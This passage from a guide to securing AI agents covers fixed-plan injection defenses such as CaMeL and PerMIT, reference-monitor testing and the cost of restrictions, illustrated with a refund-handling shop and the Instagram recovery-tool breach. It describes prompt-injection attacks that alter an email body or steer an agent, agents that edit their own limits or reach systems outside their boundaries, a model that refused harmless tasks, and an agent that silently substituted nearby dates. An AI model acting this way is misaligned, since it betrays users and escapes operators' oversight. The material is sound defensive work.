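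The last column is a rough guide, because a pattern limits what can influence an action, while an interaction type limits what the action can change. A refund that follows a fixed plan still needs the ledger check, because hostile text could change the amount.

### An email with a fixed plan

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the assistant commits to two steps:

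1. Read today's calendar.
2. Email the result to john.doe@company.com.

Suppose someone sends the user a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. The instructions can't make the assistant delete her emails, because the plan has no such step, or send the schedule to someone else, because the address came from her request. But they can change the body of the email. Her boss might receive a false meeting time, or a message in her name asking him to approve a payment.

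The guarantee is weaker when the plan leaves more details to be filled in later. If the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever the sender wants to know, the sender's text can influence what the assistant looks up and includes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even an attentive user may miss private data hidden in a draft.

For the schedule, a designer could have ordinary code copy only each meeting's start and end times and mark that period as busy. No text from the invitations would reach the boss, but he also wouldn't learn what the meetings were about.

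### How CaMeL tracks where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines code-then-execute with checks on content. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a Python program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Whenever the program has to make sense of untrusted text, it calls an isolated model that has no tools.

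For a question about a late delivery, the shop's planning model might write:

```
complaint = read_complaint(31)
order_id = isolated_model("Find the order number", complaint.text)
order = find_order(order_id)
reply = isolated_model("Answer from the order record",
                       complaint.text, order)
send_reply(complaint.sender, reply)
```

The planning model never receives the complaint, the order or the reply. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Here it records that `reply` depends on both the complaint's text and the order.

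Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the operator's policies. Suppose the shop's policy allows information from an order to go only to the customer who placed it, and a hostile complaint leads the isolated model to return a stranger's order number. The program still runs the same steps, but at the last one the interpreter detects that `reply` contains the stranger's data and blocks it from being sent. This policy wouldn't stop a reply that falsely promises the customer a free kettle, because she is allowed to see every source used in it.

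Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "control-flow integrity" for protecting the steps. Under it, the user's request and other trusted information determine a program, and the agent can make only the tool calls that the program specifies. Untrusted data may still determine which branch runs.

CaMeL did well in early tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in office work, banking, chat and travel. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, report that it was much more secure there than filtering the tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request, and that it lost comparatively little usefulness. *AgentDyn*, by an independent group (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), also describes CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDojo as near zero and its usefulness as high.

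Later tests of CaMeL were less favorable. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that it ran significantly slower than defenses based on prompts or filters because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted misleading data instead of instructions succeeded 23.1% of the time under CaMeL's normal policies. They never succeeded in its strict mode, though complete policies are hard to write in practice.

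### The loss of usefulness in multi-CaMeL

Companies often split work among several agents, and protecting each agent separately isn't enough, because one agent's output can become part of another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built multi-CaMeL, in which an agent that calls another sends the instruction separately from any data from tools. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model never receives the data.

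They tested five models on two benchmarks. AssetOpsBench covers managing industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo is their version of AgentDojo with the tools divided among several agents. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Model | AssetOpsBench: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
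| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the performance loss as modest for the strongest models. That is fair for the loss from moving from CaMeL in each agent to multi-CaMeL, but less so for the total loss. GPT-5.5 lost 8 percentage points on one benchmark and 20.6 on the other. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks on MultiAgentDojo, possibly because the benchmark resembles an attack, so its scores there are hard to interpret. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

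The average attack success rate on MultiAgentDojo fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. But no attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without protection, so on this benchmark CaMeL made it less useful without measurably improving its security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested.

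Most failures on harmless tasks occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can make another call, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already provides for one. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, so it returned data for nearby dates, and the calling program continued without accounting for the change.

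These tests used no policies on content, so they don't measure any loss of usefulness from such policies or any protection against a corrupted email body. The interpreter also misses some indirect dependencies, so it can treat a value as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The main objection to fixing the plan is that many tasks depend on what the agent reads. An agent asked to buy a kettle may find that the checkout page requires a login, and that the login requires a code sent by email. The instruction to log in comes from a third party, but the agent can't buy the kettle without following it.

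Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo hid this problem because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. They wrote 60 tasks about shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such changes and depend on a helpful instruction from a third party. The table shows GPT-4o's results with three of the defenses they tested.

| Defense | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
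|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 31.2% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. DRIFT did better because it writes a plan at the start but allows some departures from that plan after a check.

CaMeL scored zero because Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, and any system that can't replan will fail those. They also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which removed one way of handling an unexpected step. The result shows that CaMeL is unsuitable for tasks that need replanning, but not how common those tasks are in practice.

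One approach is to write a plan with more branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026) tried this with agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. The planning model writes a program for many possible screens without seeing any of them. As the program runs, one isolated model describes the screen, another checks whether a prediction such as "a cookie notice is visible" is true, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

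Foerster and colleagues report that this approach retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the restriction, and it counts the best of five attempts by the restricted agent. On a single attempt, the agent completed 28.4%. Misleading content on a screen could also steer the program into a branch that suited an attacker, and the researchers' extra checks didn't reliably prevent this.

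Other systems let the agent replan but limit what it can learn from untrusted text. *Kaer* (2026) allows only a fixed vocabulary of failure conditions to reach the planner. At the shop, these might be "order not found" and "payment declined", which are enough for the planner to choose a different step but can't carry a stranger's instructions. However, the vocabulary can't describe a problem that nobody foresaw.

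*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent with more freedom. Its planner is given the security policies, so it can choose steps that comply with them. It can also open an untrusted value, but it first has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make next. The user can then vouch for the value. If the planner opens it without the user's approval, the software treats everything in the agent's context as untrusted from then on.

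*SPA* (2026) keeps each plan fixed and has the agent write a new one whenever the user makes another request. The planner can refer to results from earlier requests but sees only descriptions of those results. This suits a conversation in which the user guides the work, but not an unattended run through 120 complaints.

Besides helping the agent resist hostile text, fixing the plan early lets the harness choose a less intrusive plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan the agent chooses. One plan may send private data to an outside service when another could complete the same task without doing so. If the agent has to submit its plan before acting, the harness can compare these alternatives first.

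### PerMIT and text that returns from memory

Many agents save notes for later sessions, so hostile text read in one session can affect another. The shop's agent might read a complaint in January, save part of it as a fact about the customer, and retrieve that note in March without the original complaint. A plan written in March offers little protection if the planning model has already read the note.

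*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) applies CaMeL's separation to memory. An isolated model searches the untrusted notes and returns handles, which are names that stand for the text without revealing it. To read a note or use it in a sensitive action, the main agent has to send it through a confirmation gate. The gate shows a person or another model the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction, and that reviewer accepts or rejects the note. If the note is accepted, the agent can read it and change its plan, so PerMIT also addresses the objection about open-ended tasks.

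Jiang and colleagues prove two guarantees and checked the core of both proofs in Lean. The first is that every argument of a sensitive tool call is either exactly what the user typed or a value that someone confirmed for that tool. The second concerns two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same starting point, user input and random choices but different untrusted notes. If D is everything the gate displays and decides, and B is everything the agent does, then

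D(ρ₁) = D(ρ₂) ⟹ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂).

Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only by changing something at the gate, which an auditor can inspect. The proofs assume that the software labels each note's source correctly, never alters stored notes and displays them faithfully.

Once someone confirms an email address for `send_reply`, the agent can use that address in any later reply, for any purpose. A note can still be false after someone confirms it. The gate also depends on people deciding carefully, but in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

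The table compares PerMIT with an undefended memory that retrieves relevant notes by search. The benchmark, Trojan Hippo, plants hostile text in one session and tries to activate it in a later one. In the PerMIT runs shown, the agent's own model made the decisions at the gate. Usefulness is the harmonic mean of seven scores, so a single low score lowers it sharply.

| Model | Undefended: usefulness | Successful attacks | PerMIT: usefulness | Successful attacks |
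|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 67% | 10% | 87% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54% | 80% | 89% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 20% | 79% | 0% |

PerMIT also changes how the agent searches its notes, which may explain why three models became more useful. GPT-5.4, which already retrieved notes almost perfectly, lost 20 points. Even when the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, so the gate had little to stop. Jiang and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt their text to deceive the model at the gate.

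### Separating the shop's complaints from its refunds

The shop can use map-reduce for its backlog because most complaints need the same few decisions. For each one, an isolated model reads the text and fills in a form:

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Problem | Damaged, late, missing, other |
| Order | One of this customer's order numbers |
| Someone may have been hurt | Yes, no |

Ordinary code rejects any other value. It then looks up the order, calculates the refund from the shop's policy and passes the amount to the refund function. It also fills in a standard reply for the type of problem. Complaints go to a person if they are marked "other" or if someone may have been hurt.

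Hidden instructions in a complaint can now do little more than put false values in that complaint's form. They might still win a refund for an intact pan, but a customer could get the same result by claiming the pan arrived broken. The instructions can't affect another customer's case or add a sentence to a reply.

But standard replies won't answer unusual questions. The shop could let the isolated model draft those answers and have a person read each one before it goes out. Staff should see the original complaint beside the draft, so they can check whether a promise in the draft came from the shop's policy or from the customer's text.

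## Testing for gaps and measuring the cost

The shop's refunds now depend on several restrictions, including the tool lists, the ledger check, the running total and the form that the isolated model fills in. Before relying on these restrictions, the developers need to find out whether a refund can get past them and how much legitimate work they block.

### The three conditions of a reference monitor

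Software that decides whether each action may go ahead is called a reference monitor. The idea goes back to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions:

1. Every action it is supposed to control passes through it.
2. The people and programs it controls cannot alter it.
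3. It is small enough for someone to verify that it works.

The shop's refund function is easy to verify because it has only about twenty lines of ordinary code. A language model that judges commands, like the classifier in Claude Code, can't be verified the same way, because nobody can work out from its parameters everything it will allow. It can still catch some dangerous commands, but only testing can show how many.

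An agent can tamper with its own limits if it can write to the place that stores them. For example, a coding agent that can edit the harness's settings file could raise its own spending limit. The shop should therefore keep the limits, the approvals and the log under an account the agent can't use.

The hardest condition to establish is usually that every action passes through the check, because the developers have to find every route to the ledger, including those they didn't build. The table lists tests for this condition and the one on tampering. The developers should run these tests on a copy of the shop's systems with no real money or customers.

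| What to test | What to try | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Other credentials | Change the ledger with every key and password the agent can read | The ledger rejects each attempt |
| Direct interfaces | Send a refund request to the payment company without calling the refund function | The payment company rejects it |
| Delegated agents | Have the read-only agent ask the backlog agent to pay a refund | The harness refuses |
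| Scheduled jobs | Have the agent edit a record that a nightly program uses to make payments | The program applies the same checks before it pays |
| Retries | Lose the reply to a refund and let the harness try again, then restart a run halfway through | The customer gets one payment, and the running total doesn't reset |
| A broken check | Disconnect the ledger while the agent is working | Refunds stop |
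| Tampering | Have the agent try to edit its limits and its log | Both edits fail |

Delegation is easy to overlook, because each agent may stay within its own permissions. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that existing authorization systems typically check only the most recent caller. If the read-only agent passes a request to the backlog agent, such a system sees a request from an agent that is allowed to pay refunds. Tallam's remedy is to give a chain of k agents only the permissions that all of them hold,

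C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ,

where Cᵢ is the set of permissions of agent i. The read-only agent can't pay refunds, so no agent acting on its behalf can either. This would also block a legitimate handover, so when the read-only agent finds that a customer is owed money, the harness has to open the refund transaction under its own authority. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees without formally proving them, and has tested only the core of the software, without a live agent.

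The developers should repeat the tests whenever they add a tool, a credential or a scheduled job. Even a perfect score can't prove that there are no gaps. Anderson's report made this point about "tiger teams", groups of experts hired to break into a system. If a team fails, its efforts "provide no basis for asserting that a system is secure", because the result depends on who was on the team. Verifying the code and the permissions directly can rule out gaps that testers never thought to try, so the monitor has to be small enough to verify.

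### What OpenAgentFlow can and cannot see

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states this limit and describes software that translates agents' clicks, tool calls and requests to other programs into a common format, checks each one just before it takes effect, and records where sensitive values came from. Suppose an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent tries to email the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, but the software can detect the payroll figures in the email and block it.

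The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the points where the developers have connected OpenAgentFlow. If the sales agent can also send email through an unconnected program, the software doesn't check that email. If the accounting agent read the payroll through an unconnected route, the software has no record of the figures and may not detect them in a later email, even one it checks.

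On 300 test cases, OpenAgentFlow blocked 95.35% of the actions it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 7.81% of the harmless ones. Many of the errors involved disguised sensitive values or harmless text that resembled a protected value. AgentSpec, given the same kind of session history, did almost as well, making 279 correct decisions to OpenAgentFlow's 282.

Chen and colleagues also ran 100 tasks on a simulated Android phone, where the block rate for attacks fell to 82.5%. They left out two runs that produced no usable record of the agent's actions. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring the accuracy of decisions, but someone looking for gaps should examine such runs first, because an action that leaves no record may have bypassed the monitor.

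### Schneider's limit on what a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor could enforce if it only watches a program and stops it before a violation. Such a monitor can't see the future, so it has to judge from the steps so far. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation becomes definite at some particular step. If Γ is the set of runs the rule allows and σ is a run that breaks the rule, then

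σ ∉ Γ ⟹ there is a step i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every τ.

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of the run, and τ is any steps that might follow. Once a run violates the rule, nothing the program does later can repair the violation. Such rules are called safety properties. "Refunds never exceed the payment" is one, because the violation is definite as soon as the excess refund goes out.

By contrast, the rule "Every customer eventually gets a reply" is never definitely broken at any step, because a reply could still come. Adding a deadline, such as 48 hours, turns the rule into a safety property, because it is definitely broken if the time runs out without a reply. But the monitor still can't enforce it, since stopping the agent doesn't send the reply. Schneider notes that not every safety property has a monitor that can enforce it. To make sure customers get replies, the shop needs something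 that acts, such as the rule that passes unfinished complaints to a person.

Rules about disclosure can also fall outside the limit. Whether an email reveals a secret may depend on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, which can't be determined from a single run. In practice, a monitor enforces a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send any message after it has read a file. That prevents the leak but also blocks many harmless messages.

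A stricter rule never makes a monitor less safe in Schneider's sense, even if it blocks every action. A monitor that blocked everything would pass every test in the table above except the one for retries, which requires a payment to go through. LoopSkill came close to this extreme when it failed to complete any of its own workflows, so a designer has to measure completed work as well as blocked attacks.

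### Three ways that harm can still occur

One possible gap is a route that avoids the check, such as staff paying refunds on the payment company's website. In tests during 2026, agents reached systems outside their intended boundaries, so a designer should look for such routes even when no attacker is involved. The designer can fix the gap by closing the route or putting the check where every route has to pass.

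The check may also enforce the wrong rule, such as one that ignores earlier refunds. The tests for other routes wouldn't reveal this. Someone who understands the refund policy needs to write example cases with known answers for the developers, including awkward ones such as a second refund on the same order.

Finally, an agent can cause harm with an action that every rule correctly allows, such as a refund to a customer who lies about a broken pan. No rule over the ledger can detect the lie, so the shop relies on the agent's judgment, a limit on each refund and a person who looks for patterns afterward.

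An opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives an example of such a pattern. An agent that tries to keep customers from leaving is allowed to offer discounts of up to 15%. If it learns to offer 15% every time, each offer is within the rules, but over a thousand conversations the company loses a lot of money. The article suggests a weekly database query that flags any agent whose average discount exceeds 14.5%. The shop could run a similar query for refunds close to the £50 limit.

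### The hijacked Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted tool that Meta had built for locked-out users. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. Because of a bug in a separate part of the code, the system failed to check that the email address belonged to the account, so attackers received reset links for other people's accounts.

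According to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people. Meta discovered it on 31 May, 44 days after it began on 17 April. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the figure as a minimum. But Meta's letter calls the Nebraska count an upper bound, because some account owners may have reset their own passwords, and Meta probably counted the total the same way.

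Meta states that attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. But security researchers quoted in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) said that accounts with this protection were vulnerable too. Engadget also cites a report that people on Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March, before the start date in Maine's records. Meta has the best access to the evidence but also a reason to present the incident as limited.

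The tool was permitted to send reset links, and Meta writes that it "functioned as intended". The harm came from where the link went. The case combines two failures, because a permitted action caused the harm but a working check on the address would have prevented it. O'Reilly's article blames the design, which let a language model start a change to someone's account without an independent check of who was asking. A more careful model might have flagged some requests as suspicious, but it couldn't have matched addresses to accounts without data from the software.

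The article also warns that sending a code to a new email address is an inadequate check, because it proves only that the person controls that address, not that she owns the account. But requiring the address on file fails some people who are locked out because they have lost access to that email. They need another way to prove who they are, probably with help from a person.

A short test could have caught the bug. A tester would request a reset for a test account, give an unrelated address, and check that the system refuses. They would then repeat this through every route that leads to a reset. Monitoring could also have caught it, because the number of reset links sent to addresses not on file should have been zero every day.

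Meta disabled the tool on the day of the discovery and canceled the outstanding links. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports claims from a Telegram channel that Meta had at first removed only a button and left the underlying interface open. Those claims are unconfirmed and conflict with Meta's letter, but the mistake they describe is common, and the test for direct interfaces would reveal it.

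### Five costs to measure

The best way to measure the cost of a restriction is to run the same tasks with and without it, using the same model and several attempts per task. The shop could replay old complaints on a copy of its systems and record the following:

| Cost | How to measure it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks blocked | Have a person judge every rejection | Counting a rejected call as a lost task when the agent corrected it and finished |
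| Tasks completed | Compare the final records with the right answers | Assuming that a task succeeded because no rule fired |
| Delay | Time each task from request to result, including the slowest ones | Timing only the check itself |
| Human approvals | Count the requests and the minutes each one takes | Assuming that people read every request carefully |
| Upkeep | Log the hours spent on rules, tool descriptions and false alarms | Counting only the work of building the system |

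Limits can also improve an agent's performance, as the gates on airline bookings did by raising the share of tasks it completed. Delay needs to be measured carefully because the check itself is often the fastest part. OpenAgentFlow's fixed rules took less than half a millisecond in 99% of cases, and Atomix's bookkeeping took microseconds, while Cordon added about six seconds per task when someone approved every request. Repeatedly retrying a rejected action also uses time and money, so O'Reilly's article recommends stopping the agent after a set number of attempts, such as three.

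Developers have to update the rules when the business changes, but they shouldn't need new rules for a new model. The article argues that rules are therefore cheaper in the long run than prompts, which developers have to retest with every new model. That is plausible, but the article gives no figures for the hours involved.

False alarms per action can look deceptively rare. On a public benchmark of 1,220 actions, OpenAgentFlow wrongly stopped 1.96% of the safe ones. If a task takes 20 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

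1 − (1 − 0.0196)²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The rate also varied with the test, from 1.96% on that benchmark to 7.81% on the 300 cases, so a designer can't assume a published rate will hold for other work.

### What happens when the tools change

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of tools on the same tasks. In one, the agent had a terminal and separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. In the other, it did this work through the terminal alone. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed and the average cost per task.

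| Model | Software bugs: all tools | Terminal only | Command-line tasks: all tools | Terminal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

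The smallest model did much worse without the separate tools. It kept calling tools that no longer existed, and 66% of its runs on the command-line tasks ended that way. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with only the terminal and cost about half as much on software bugs, because it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral scored 23 points lower on software bugs but almost 7 points higher on command-line tasks. There were only 89 command-line tasks, and the smallest model's drop was the only statistically significant difference on them.

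Narrow tools are easier to check than a terminal, but the study by Fan and colleagues can't show how much less useful an agent would become, if at all, if they replaced its terminal. Both conditions included a terminal, and Fan and colleagues kept the permission checks the same throughout. The study does show that the effect of changing an agent's tools depends on the model and the task, so a designer has to test the replacement with the model and tasks in question.

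Few studies directly compare fixed workflows with free agents on the same tasks. Oota and colleagues came close by comparing agents that chose each step with procedures run by software, but they measured completed tasks and didn't count unwanted changes.

### A month of 10,000 tasks

Suppose a hotel chain's agent handles 10,000 requests a month, and a new restriction wrongly blocks 3% of them. A member of staff then spends eight minutes on each blocked request, which costs €4. The monthly cost is

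10,000 × 0.03 × €4 = €1,200.

If the restriction also prevents five harmful changes that would have cost €1,000 each, such as refunds to the wrong guest, it saves €5,000 and leaves the hotel €3,800 better off overall.

The restriction breaks even when the savings equal the cost. If b is the share of tasks it wrongly blocks, c the cost of each, and L the loss from a harmful change, the break-even rate of prevented changes is

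h = b × c / L = 0.03 × €4 / €1,000 = 0.012%,

or 1.2 in 10,000 tasks. Adding the other costs raises this rate. If approvals take €300 of staff time a month and upkeep takes €500, the total cost is €2,000, and the restriction has to prevent two harmful changes a month. If it catches only 80% of them, harmful attempts have to be more common still, at 2.5 a month.

The rate of harmful changes is the hardest number to estimate. Suppose the hotel runs the agent for a month without the restriction and finds no harmful changes. The true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would produce a clean month about 5% of the time. That rate is well above the simple break-even rate of 0.012%, so one clean month isn't enough to show that the restriction is unnecessary. The hotel would need about 25,000 clean tasks, and someone would have to check that no harmful change went unnoticed.

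The same reasoning can help choose between two checks. On the benchmark of 1,220 actions, OpenAgentFlow used fixed rules to decide which actions to send to a language model for a final decision. Chen and colleagues also had the same model judge every action directly. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Method | Unsafe actions missed, of 352 | Safe actions wrongly stopped, of 868 | Correct decisions |
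|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentFlow | 12 | 17 | 97.62% |
| The model alone | 5 | 99 | 91.48% |

OpenAgentFlow has a better overall score than the model alone. It raised 82 fewer false alarms but missed seven more unsafe actions. On this benchmark, the model alone would be the better choice if a missed unsafe action cost more than about 12 times as much as a false alarm. But 29% of the benchmark's actions were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. If only five in 10,000 were unsafe, the model alone would be better only if a miss cost more than about 9,500 times as much as a false alarm, or €38,000 if each false alarm cost €4.

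### A rare and very large loss

A few failures do cost that much. If the hotel's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of deleting the whole booking system, at a cost of €2 million, and the restriction prevents it, the restriction saves an average of €2,000 a month. The table leaves out approvals and upkeep.

| Harm the restriction prevents | Expected monthly saving | Cost of blocked tasks | Net result |
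|---|---|---|---|
| Five changes at €1,000 each | €5,000 | €1,200 | €3,800 gain |
| One change at €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,200 | €200 loss |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing €2 million | €2,000 | €1,200 | €800 gain |

In the last row, the restriction is worth having even if it never prevents a small mistake. The disaster has a 1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 6% chance of happening within five years, so in the other 94% of cases the restriction would look like a pure expense in the hotel's records.

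The break-even chance for this loss is €1,200 / €2,000,000 = 0.06% a month, or about once in 139 years. Nobody can estimate a new agent's failure rate that precisely. An average also doesn't reflect how the loss would affect the business. A chain with €500,000 in reserve couldn't survive losing €2 million, so it has good reason to pay more than the expected loss to prevent it.

O'Reilly's article similarly argues for accepting false alarms because passing a case to a person has a predictable cost, while a harmful action may not. Whether this holds depends on the task. Delaying a refund by a day might cost €4 in staff time, but blocking the correction of a double booking could leave a family without a room at midnight. The hotel should look at its worst false alarms as well as their average cost.

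The hotel can also deal with the large loss separately from the small ones. Almost no guest request requires deleting the booking system, so the hotel can remove that permission from the agent's credentials. If this blocks one legitimate task a month, it costs €4, compared with an expected loss of €2,000. The hotel can then weigh the €1,200 cost of the broader restriction against only the smaller mistakes it prevents.
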